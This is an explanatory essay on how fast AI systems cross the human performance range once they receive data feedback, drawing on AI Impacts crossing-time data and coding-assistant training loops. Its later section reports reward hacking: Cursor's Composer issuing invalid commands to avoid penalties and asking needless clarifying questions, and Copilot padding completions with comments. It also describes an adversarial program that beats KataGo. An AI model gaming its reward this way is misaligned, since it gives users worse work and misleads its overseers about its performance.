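# Do AI Systems Reach Human Level Within a Few Years of Getting Data on a Task?

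## The claim and what would make it true

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems improve at a task by adjusting to examples and results, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote. Such systems now beat the best people at Go and outscore trained people at labelling photographs. On some tasks, they went from clearly worse than people to clearly better in only a few years. Several forecasters have concluded that what a machine cannot do today is a poor guide to what it will do soon. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that studies trends in AI, illustrates this with a table that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and could not do. The table includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025.

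In its strongest form, the claim is that a system that fails at a task today will reach human level at that task two to five years after data feedback begins. Data feedback is information about how well a system did its task, which its developers gather while it does the task and use to improve it. A translation service has data feedback if it logs its users' corrections and the developer trains the next version on them. A Go program that plays against itself and learns from who won also has data feedback, but only the translation service has data from use, meaning data feedback from real users or real operation. A fixed collection of translated books provides neither, however large, because it doesn't change in response to the system's mistakes.

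The strong form of the claim applies to every task, including those that are physical, social, or hard to grade. It does not depend on anyone inventing a better learning method in the meantime.

### Who has made it

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, came closest to stating the full claim in 2016, when he told an audience that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists, though he allowed that it might take ten. He reasoned that the software would get far more experience than any doctor. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no pushback from the two other leading researchers on the stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. Only Hinton's prediction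 that AI would take over the diagnostic task bears on the claim, and Gans separates it from Hinton's advice about whom to train.

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, made a much broader version of the claim in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Douglas thought that an AI able to step into a white-collar job was "very likely" within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five. Bricken added that office tasks would be automated in five years even if research stalled, because data on them is valuable and easy enough to collect. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms would suffice with enough of the right data. Both forecasts count from the date of the interview rather than from when data on a task becomes available.

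The data Douglas described is also only partly data feedback. He talked about training on "every screen in America", but recordings of people at work don't show how well the system itself did. Other signals he mentioned do qualify: whether a website the model built works, whether it goes down, and whether people like it. Patel (2025) rejected the forecast in an essay the following month. He expected more data to make little difference to office work until models could keep learning on the job, as employees do.

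Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, gave a version closer to the strong form. He told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025) that he thinks less about when the work will be finished than about "the date when the flywheel starts", meaning when robots are useful enough to go out into the world, collect experience and improve from it. He hoped this would happen within one or two years, and when Patel pressed him, he gave five years as his median for a robot that could run a house. The gap between those estimates is three or four years, which falls inside the two-to-five-year band. Levine did not calculate that gap himself, and he made his forecast conditional on a bit of luck and answers to some open research questions.

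*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the related claim that, although it may take time to build an AI that can do a task at all, an AI that reaches human level tends to overtake people quickly, because computer hardware has speed, memory and focus that brains lack. This claim doesn't cover how long an AI takes to reach human level, so someone could accept it and still expect a system that fails at a task today to keep failing for decades.

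Hinton spoke of one profession, Levine of robots, and Douglas and Bricken of office work under heavy investment. None of them stated the general rule to be tested here, that AI systems reach human level on any task within two to five years of the start of data feedback.

### Counting from when, and up to what

The human range is the span of performance from an untrained person to the best expert. At a skilled task it can be wide, so "human level" means little until someone names the bar. The start date matters as much. An invented example has all the usual choices in it. Suppose that software for grading timber, which sorts sawn boards by their knots and cracks, had this history:

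- 1990: a university lab builds the first program that anyone intends seriously. It grades worse than a passer-by would. (Start date: first serious attempt.)
- 2012: a newer program scores as well as somebody who read the grading rules that morning. (Bar: untrained person. Also a start date: first untrained-human score.)
- 2016: a sawmill installs the software, and a grader's corrections go back to the developer. (Start date: first deployment.)
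- 2018: the software matches experienced graders on a test set of boards. (Bar: trained expert.)
- 2020: the mill runs whole shifts with nobody checking, and customers complain no more than before. (Bar: reliable replacement for a worker.)

The crossing time is the number of years from a stated start date until the software reaches a stated bar. This one history gives eight crossing times. For one other pairing of start date and bar, the software had passed the bar before the start date.

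| Counting from | To untrained person (2012) | To trained expert (2018) | To reliable replacement (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious attempt (1990) | 22 years | 28 years | 30 years |
| First untrained-human score (2012) | 0 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| First deployment (2016) | already passed | 2 years | 4 years |

Three forecasters could report that timber grading took two, eight and thirty years, and all have the facts right. The strong claim counts from the beginning of data feedback, which in this example is closest to first deployment. That choice favours short answers, because a mill buys grading software only when it is already fairly good, and much of the difficulty may lie in the 26 years before the count begins. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the lab had almost no data feedback in those years, so they are weak evidence of how fast a system improves once it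 has some.

Real histories have the same ambiguity. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and 3 more to reach that of a trained one. Poker shows that a first serious attempt can start within the human range. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the first serious poker program was Michael Caro's ORAC, which mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker but seems to have been better than a first-time player. It is hard to say how much better, because reports that it had beaten professional-level players the year before rest on private tests.

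AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting, has asked how long machines took to go from the worst performance to average human skill, and how long they took to go from there to superhuman skill. Asher Ellis set out to answer both questions for several tasks but, mostly for practical reasons, switched to comparing the strengths and errors of programs and people.

The replacement bar is the hardest of the three to pin down because it depends on what somebody would accept in practice. A staff member at Epoch AI applied it to tasks from their own job, counting a task as done only if they would want to use the output. One task was to analyse some data and write a publishable article about the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced a post with so many problems of style and accuracy that the staff member would rather have started again, even allowing for two rounds of comments from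 colleagues. The post looked fine on the surface, and an untrained person might well have found it impressive. The staff member put the chance of an AI succeeding at this task at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around late 2028 or early 2029.

### The five premises

Two lines of reasoning lead to the claim. One is a base-rate argument: past systems crossed in a few years, so the next one will. The other concerns the mechanism, in which data arrives, the system learns from it and its errors become rarer. Either could supply the figure of two to five years, and both need a further step to get from a good score to a job done. Written out as premises:

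1. The past cases resemble the new task.
2. The system will get data on the task.
3. The data show what a good result is.
4. Error falls fast enough as the data grow.
5. A human-level score means human-level work.

A forecaster can use past cases to make a forecast about a new task only if the task resembles them. The past cases form a reference class, the set from which the forecaster takes a base rate. A Go program can play an enormous number of games under fixed rules and learn for certain who won each one. Anyone who applies its crossing time to running a building site must think that the differences between the two tasks matter little. This premise would be weaker if tasks without fixed rules, easily repeated attempts and clear outcomes had regularly taken far longer than tasks with them.

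Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he names two developments that would count against this view: significant generalization from games to more open-ended tasks, and truly convincing simulations. Either one would make the old cases a better guide to new ones.

A system must be good and safe enough to use before it can collect data from use and improve that way. In his interview with Patel, Levine suggests starting with robots that have narrower jobs, since they can be deployed earlier. He also thinks household robots have an easier start than self-driving cars did, because a robot can often correct a mistake at the sink and learn from it, while a mistake on the road has serious consequences.

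Douglas told Patel that robots lag behind coding models because software engineering has the internet and the code-sharing site GitHub, while no comparable record of human movement exists.

Deployment alone does not settle the matter either. Patel told Levine that companies had already deployed language models widely without an obvious flywheel, in which use of a model leads to its improvement. Levine replied that a flywheel arguably exists with people in the loop, since developers watch what their models do and then change them. A system would therefore count against the premise if it were used for years but little or no usable data got back to training, whether because of privacy rules or because users never reported what went wrong.

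Even if the records do come back, they help only if they separate good results from bad ones. Levine's example is a robot folding a T-shirt. If the fold goes wrong, everyone can see it, and the robot can try again. Someone who gets a wrong answer from an AI assistant may never find out, and then the log of that conversation looks like a success. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher commenting on Patel's essay, adds that a system that grades its own work needs a grader that stays accurate even while the system learns to score well with it. He considers current AIs worse than people at this, though improving. If the share of answers that users accept rises year after year while independent experts, judging blind, find the answers no better, then the system has been learning something other than the task from the data.

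The premise about speed depends on the learning curve, which relates the amount of training data to the error that remains. The claim is true only if the curve reaches the chosen bar with the data available within two to five years. Greenblatt lists sample efficiency, how much a system learns from each example, as the other respect in which current AIs trail people. Douglas suggested to Patel that wide deployment would make up for this even if models were a thousand times less efficient at learning than humans.

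If a model needs a thousand times as much practice as a person, ten thousand copies that pool what they learn get the equivalent of ten human years of practice in one year. This works only as long as the copies keep encountering situations the others have not. Douglas also concedes that some feedback can't be sped up, since progress in biology has to wait for cells to grow. It would count against the premise if a model's error rate levelled off above the human rate while data kept arriving. It would also count against the premise if the error rate were still falling, but so slowly that reaching the human rate would take more examples than the task will generate in five years.

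The remaining question is whether a system that scores at human level on a task can also do the job. Reading images, for example, is one part of what radiologists do. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton later explained that he had spoken too broadly in his forecast and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

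Patel makes the same distinction about a much more ordinary job. In 2025 a leading model could technically rewrite his podcast transcripts, but he kept hiring a person because the person learned his preferences over the months and the model did not. He thought that if progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Greenblatt doubts that explanation of the transcript problem and suspects that some fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) would have solved it.

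Employment figures alone are a poor test of this premise, because an employer may keep a worker for legal or liability reasons after the machine has become good enough. A better test is whether the people who receive the output use it unchanged. A benchmark has not measured the work if a system outscores experts on it but those experts still have to redo much of the system's output.

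## How long past systems took to pass the human range

The base rate for this forecast depends on how long machines took to pass through the human range on past tasks. AI Impacts compiled six of these times, one in 2018 and five in October 2020. In five of the six cases, machines took about twenty years or longer.

| Task | Start date and level | End date and bar | Years | What the final system drew on |
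|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best person | about 49 | Search and scoring rules written by programmers |
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the best person | about 38 | Search and scoring rules written by programmers |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the best person | over 30 | Human games and self-play |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, high professional | about 20 | Human games, then self-play |
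| ImageNet photographs | 2012, untrained person | 2015, one trained annotator | 3 | A fixed set of labelled photographs |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below expert | 2016, level with experts | 20 | A fixed set of eye photographs graded by doctors |

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. The dates are less certain than they look in a table, and some are based on very little evidence.

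AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from beginner level to better than the best human. It uses Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. A beginner rates around 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. The 1957 start date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, while Internet Chess Club (2025) says programs could beat human beginners by 1967. The end date is 2006 because a program called Rybka was then rated 2902, above the top-rated human, Garry Kasparov, at 2851. AI Impacts doesn't use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, because winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player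 overall. Counting from 1967 to Deep Blue's win still gives thirty years.

Chess programs were slow to cross the upper half of the human range too. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly list, which begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631, a little above the average player's rating of about 1500. No program on the list passed the best humans until 2005.

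AI Impacts calls its own data on draughts somewhat unreliable. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television in 1956, and part of the evidence that it played at beginner level is that IBM's share price is said to have jumped when shareholders saw it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) has firmer evidence from a few years later, when the program beat a man who later became Connecticut state champion. The end date is also less clear-cut, because the program Chinook took the world title in 1994 without winning a game of the match. It drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. By 2007 Chinook's developers had a program that nobody can beat (Geller, 2007, *Checkmate for checkers*).

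StarCraft is a strategy game in which both sides gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) estimates that the crossing took about 21 years, though his start and end dates are 20 years apart. He starts at the game's release, because people who write StarCraft programs told him that a bot could beat a new player from the outset. He ends in December 2018, when AlphaStar, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5-0. Korzekwa labels this end point "superhuman" in his table, which is too generous, because MaNa seems to have come only 13th in that year's championship circuit. Some people were still better than AlphaStar ten months later, when it could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video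 game StarCraft 2* (2019).

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a doctor or algorithm catches, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes they clear. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found that 14 ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The earliest algorithm, from 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. Google's algorithm of late 2016 reached 97.5% and 93.4%, similar to the eight ophthalmologists in its test. Johnson puts the interval at "around ten years", although 1996 and 2016 are twenty years apart.

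That makes retinopathy arguably the slowest case in the table, since those twenty years cover only the last part of the human range. Scores didn't rise steadily in between. A 2007 system had 86% sensitivity and 77% specificity, both lower than the 1996 program's. Teams tested on different photographs, so part of the apparent slowness may be noise. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that even on one shared set of US veterans' images, seven algorithms ranged from 51% to 86% sensitivity.

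### Three years on ImageNet

Of the six intervals, only ImageNet's was short. The test gives a system five guesses at what a photograph shows and counts the answer as correct if any guess is right. The best entry in the 2010 contest got 28.2% of the images wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut this to 15.3%, and in 2015 a much deeper network from Microsoft reached about 4.5%.

AI Impacts needed human scores to turn these error rates into a crossing time. For the lower bar, its researchers took the test and asked a few friends to try it. The five people who took it had a median error of 19%. They had no time limit, so their scores depended partly on how long they were willing to keep improving their guesses. For the upper bar, AI Impacts used the score of an annotator who had practised on a few hundred images and then labelled 1,500 more with an error of 5.1%. AlexNet was the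 first entry below 19% and Microsoft's network was below 5.1%, so the crossing took three years.

The answer depends on which of the five people sets the lower bar. The worst had an error of 26%, roughly the same as the winning program in 2011, and counting from that program gives four years. The best had an error of 11%, which AlexNet did not reach, and counting from the first program that did gives two years or less. Five acquaintances of AI researchers are too few to show which estimate is closest to the truth for untrained people in general.

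The upper bar is one person's error rate, measured on 1,500 images. An error of 5.1% is about 77 mistakes, so chance could easily shift the rate by a percentage point in either direction, which is more than the gap between 5.1% and 4.5%. This uncertainty has little effect on the date, because Microsoft got its error down to 3.6% by December 2015, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* records. The choice of bar matters more. That project treats 5.1% as average human performance. It sets the beginner's bar at about twice that error, which programs reached in 2013, and the superhuman bar at half of it, which they reached in 2017. By these definitions, programs took four years to go from beginner to superhuman.

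The figure of three years could therefore be anything from one to six, depending on the human baseline. No reasonable baseline would make it twenty, so ImageNet is a fast case in that sense. AI Impacts counts over 14 years to the untrained person's level because it starts earlier, with LeNet, an image-recognition network from 1998.

The three years for ImageNet and the 49 for chess are also hard to compare because they end at different levels of human skill. Chess has had generations of professionals, and its period ends when a system beats the best of them. Nobody competes at labelling ImageNet photographs, and the annotator who set the bar had practised on a few hundred images. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well a highly talented and trained person could do. If the bar for chess were a player with a few weeks' practice, its period would be much shorter too.

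### Why Go supports both sides

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and by 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners. The 1987 date is uncertain because the early programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies instead on informed guesses from the developer of a successful Go program and from a Go wiki.

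She ends the count in 2017. In May of that year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and in October DeepMind announced a version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. She reasons that the October version would win more than half its games against Ke Jie if the May version would have won more than 11%. By this count, Go programs took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman.

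The same history can also support an argument for fast progress. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recalls that in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4-1. DeepMind had begun the project around 2014, so it took about two years to reach that level.

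Both counts are accurate. The long one measures how long Go programs stayed within the human range while small teams worked on them with whatever computers they had. The short one measures how long a large, well-funded team needed once suitable methods and machines existed. The long count is the better guide if a new task is like Go in 1987, and the short count is better if it is like Go in 2014, but it is hard to know in advance which applies.

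In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage tries to separate the factors that changed when DeepMind started working on Go. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than developers had reported using for any earlier Go program. In DeepMind's own tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly from amateur to professional strength. Brundage suggests that if the project had started 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have carried the same methods from amateur to superhuman in one leap. The time a system takes to cross the human range, counted from the start of a project, can therefore be short because nobody made a serious attempt until the hardware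 was ready.

The victory was also less of a break from earlier progress than it seemed. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in 2015, which was off by one year. Progress then slowed before picking up again shortly before AlphaGo, so he might have revised the forecast if he had repeated it. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had expected the milestone to take another decade. Yamashita's extrapolation from thirty years of slow progress was more accurate than Coulom's estimate.

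### Grace's argument and the reply from deep learning

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argued in January 2015 in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that AI systems generally pass through the human range slowly. She was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had argued that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, so a machine that reaches the ordinary person's level should pass Einstein almost at once. Grace (2015) replied that chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players, Go programs were on a similar path, and backgammon had taken about two decades. She knew of a few cases that took years rather than decades, but the most salient were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic, simple board games and narrow perceptual tasks.

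She then argues that if each narrow skill passes through the human range gradually, and different skills do so at different times, a general AI system that combines them should not improve suddenly either. She adds that it isn't clear why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one.

The sample is the weakest part of this evidence. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, which sets out the evidence behind the essay, notes that most of its cases are board games. Its one quiz-show example suggests how hard it can be to measure the time taken. IBM's Watson went from the lower end of champion level at *Jeopardy!* to beating the record-holder Ken Jennings in two or three years, but the suggested minimum of a decade for the whole human range is a guess based on other games. Poker, which that page leaves out, later fitted the pattern. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts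 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, for programs to go from better than average to unbeatable at limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

Grace also gave reasons why general AI might be different. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more training data might drive progress elsewhere. Human-like thinking might also gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points when their hardware doubles. For people, she attempts a rough calculation from brain size:

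- Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is around 7 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
- The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, which turns 7 standard deviations of size into roughly 2 of intelligence.
- If intelligence accounts for about half of a person's chess performance, the gain is 1 standard deviation in chess, or about 300 Elo points.

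She rightly calls each of these correlations problematic. A correlation among people with ordinary brains can't be used to predict what doubling a brain would do. But the calculation shows that anyone defending fast crossings would need to establish that newer systems gain several times more from each doubling than chess programs did.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested old and new versions of the chess program Stockfish against each other. It attributes 30 to 50% of the recent gain in strength to hardware and the rest to better algorithms. Those programs were already far stronger than any human, so the split may have been different when chess programs were still within the human range.

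Grace's cases come from before deep learning took over, so they may not be representative of later systems. In February 2015, within a few weeks of her essay, a Microsoft network beat the trained annotator's score on ImageNet. AlphaGo followed a year later. Brundage found that programs for Atari video games were near human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, their median score across the games was well above the human score, and their mean was around six times the human score. DeepMind and Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft, announced their StarCraft project in November 2016, and AlphaStar beat professionals 25 months later. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists expert baselines that general systems passed between 2023 and 2026.

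In 2018, DeepMind first entered AlphaFold, its program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, in CASP, a blind test that researchers in the field hold every two years. AlphaFold came first but was well short of the accuracy of laboratory methods. Two years later, a redesigned version came close to laboratory accuracy on roughly two-thirds of the proteins, although other teams had been entering CASP since 1994. Laboratory accuracy is also an odd standard to call human level, because it is the accuracy of an experiment rather than of a person making the same prediction.

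These cases do show that crossing the human range doesn't always take the decades Grace reported. They are weaker evidence that crossings are now faster in general, because most of the short times are measured from when a strong team with a lot of hardware took up a problem that others had worked on for years. For this reason, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a later defence of the view that crossings are slow, does not count the hours in which DeepMind's later programs taught themselves chess and Go. It measures from when any machine first reaches a minimal level at the task, and it accepts only generative art as a possible fast exception. It acknowledges, though, that the self-play results may be more relevant to forecasting how quickly future systems will cross.

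Grace and Yudkowsky disagree about how wide the human range is, whereas the two-to-five-year claim is about how fast systems progress once data feedback begins. Someone could accept every date in the table and still expect a modern system with plenty of feedback to take two years. To support that expectation, they would need examples of systems with that kind of feedback, and only the game-playing programs here come close.

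### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

An end date in the table marks a win or a score, and a system can achieve either while still having weaknesses that no expert would have. Slate Star Codex suggests that machines stay in the human range for so long partly because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average falls in between.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) concludes that AlphaStar probably beat MaNa, a professional StarCraft II player, through speed. DeepMind had pointed to limits on AlphaStar's speed, and over a whole game it gave fewer commands than MaNa, about 180 a minute against 270. But many of MaNa's commands only switched back and forth between the same units, while AlphaStar's were concentrated in combat. Korzekwa counted the commands each side gave during battles and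 found that in every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it had a five-second burst at a rate of nearly 500 a minute or more, all of them accurate. He could not confirm that any professional exceeded 400 to 450 a minute in combat.

In January 2019 MaNa played a new version of AlphaStar that had to move its view around the map as a person does. He won by exploiting an obvious mistake it kept making in managing its units. Korzekwa thinks the loss had more to do with the restricted view and shorter training time than with a flaw that earlier versions also had, but he points out that top human players don't lose by repeating the same obvious mistake.

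KataGo, a freely available Go program, is a starker case. It learned by self-play and is stronger than any human under normal conditions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their attacker went on to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger, which a competent person would notice, until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during the games.

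KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences: this training, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

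The 2017 date for Go still stands, since KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. But an enormous amount of feedback left a weakness that ordinary opponents never exposed. A program trained by self-play learns about the positions that its own copies tend to reach, so if the copies never build the ring, the program never learns to defend it.

### What the systems learned from

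The table's last column matters more to the two-to-five-year claim than the column of years. Programmers wrote most of the game knowledge in Chinook and Rybka. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov nine years before Rybka's rating passed his, also relied heavily on its makers' knowledge of chess, as Brundage notes. The decades in these rows mainly reflect faster computers and better programming. A defender of the claim can reasonably exclude these rows because the programs did not depend on a growing supply of feedback.

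The image systems and AlphaFold learned from fixed collections of data. The ImageNet contestants trained on photographs that people had already labelled, Google's retinopathy algorithm on photographs that ophthalmologists had graded, and AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. None of these systems used data feedback, so their progress shows how fast accuracy can rise when researchers improve their methods on a good dataset, but not how fast a system learns in use.

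AlphaGo and AlphaStar had data feedback in the full sense. Each learned first from records of human games and then improved by playing itself. Each project took about two years to beat leading professionals, and self-play took up only part of that time. The Atari programs also learned from their own play and passed human level within about three years of DeepMind's first paper on them in 2013. If the claim covered only tasks of this kind, the evidence for it would be fairly good.

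But the feedback in these games was unusually plentiful and reliable, and losing a game wasted only computing time. Each version of AlphaStar that beat MaNa had played the equivalent of hundreds of years of StarCraft. A hospital or a delivery company can't speed up its work like that.

The systems in the table had real users only late, if at all, and none of them reached its human bar by learning from those users. DeepMind, for example, put an experimental AlphaStar on the public European server in July 2019, seven months after its wins over professionals, so the games on that server cannot explain those wins.

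## How data from use improves a system, and how quickly

Commercial products get feedback from their users, whereas the game-playing programs got it by playing against themselves. Coding assistants are an unusually well-documented example. Programmers accept or reject their suggestions all day, and the companies that sell these tools have published accounts of how they train on the responses. The figures in those accounts are the companies' own claims.

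### One turn of the loop

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company retrains this model on what users do with its suggestions:

1. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which comes to over 400 million requests a day. Each time, it either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
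2. The editor records whether the user accepted the suggestion.
3. Cursor converts that record into a reward, a number that training then pushes up. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
4. Cursor retrains the model so that it produces more of what earned a high reward and less of what earned a low one.
5. Cursor releases the new version, and users' responses to it become the data for the next turn.

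The reward values favor showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. If that chance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better. The model therefore learns when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest.

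This training method needs responses to the current version's suggestions, because responses to an older version don't show how people would react to the new one. Cursor therefore has to release each version before it can collect the data to improve it. Jain says that releasing a version and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Each pass through the loop takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Before each release, Cursor tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse at something. GitHub, which sells the rival assistant Copilot, describes a more cautious process for one of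 its models. It trains dozens of candidates a month and tests them offline, then on its own staff, and finally in A/B experiments, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one.

A five-hour retraining loop could run more than 1,700 times in a year, so retraining time would not explain why a system took years to reach human level. Progress depends on how much the model learns from each batch of data and whether it learns the right thing. Jackson and colleagues say their signal is so noisy that they need large batches to see any progress.

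### What the signal measures

Acceptances are only one kind of signal. The main kinds differ in what they cost, how long they take to arrive and how closely they track a good result:

| Signal | Cost | Delay | How well it tracks a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and acceptances | Almost nothing | Seconds | Loosely, since people accept poor results and ignore good ones |
| Corrections | Some of a user's or expert's time | Minutes to days | Well if the person is competent, but no correction may only mean that nobody checked |
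| Measured outcomes | Cheap to record, though failures may be expensive | Days to years | Closely, unless other causes also affect the outcome |
| Automatic checks | Work to write them, then computing time | Seconds to hours | Only as well as the check covers the task |
| Self-play | Computing time | The length of a simulated game | Exactly, for who won under fixed rules |

The first three rows are data from use.

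In *The Four Waves of A.I* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee describes two of these signals for a popular audience. People label data automatically as they browse, by what they click and buy and what they don't, and lending software learns from which borrowers repaid. Repayment is much closer than a click to what the business cares about, but it takes longer to observe. A lender that makes five-year loans gets its first complete set of results at the end of the two-to-five-year period, although some borrowers will have defaulted sooner.

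Optimising for signals that are easy to collect can produce unwanted behaviour. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and then keep. An early version trained by reward padded its code with comments because the training had over-optimised for longer completions, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

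Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the task better. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. It also learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

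They argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use than in simulation, because a model that cheats in a simulator just scores higher, while cheating in a product annoys users who are trying to get things done. But in the case of the clarifying questions, users' reactions did not correct the model, and somebody still had to check what it was learning from the data. The company's staff noticed the change through monitoring and rewrote the reward.

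Automatic checks have the same weakness. To train a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working software, had the model rebuild them, and used the software's tests as the reward. Cursor reports that creating such tasks on a large scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

The type of feedback also changes as a system takes on more of a job. Most interactions with Composer are short, and feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. If an assistant works for a week at a time, each copy gets at most 52 such judgments a year, so it would take a great many copies to collect as much feedback as a tool that gets a response every minute.

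### How fast error falls

The learning curve gives a way to estimate how long all this should take. A common form is

E(n) = F + a·n^(−b)

where E(n) is the error after training on n examples. F is the floor, the error that more data cannot remove. The rest, a·n^(−b), shrinks as the data grow: a sets how large it is and b sets how fast it shrinks. Progress depends on multiplying the data rather than adding to them. If b is 0.3, every tenfold increase in data halves the removable error. If b is 0.1, a tenfold increase removes only about a fifth of it.

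Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured b for several tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading models of the time on random slices of a dataset, each about twice as large as the one before. For each slice, they looked for the best model size, then measured the error on examples the model had not seen.

| Task and measure | b | Data needed to halve the measure |
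|---|---|---|
| Photographs, correct label among five guesses | 0.488 | about 4 times |
| Photographs, correct label on the first guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| German-to-English translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.066 | over 30,000 times |

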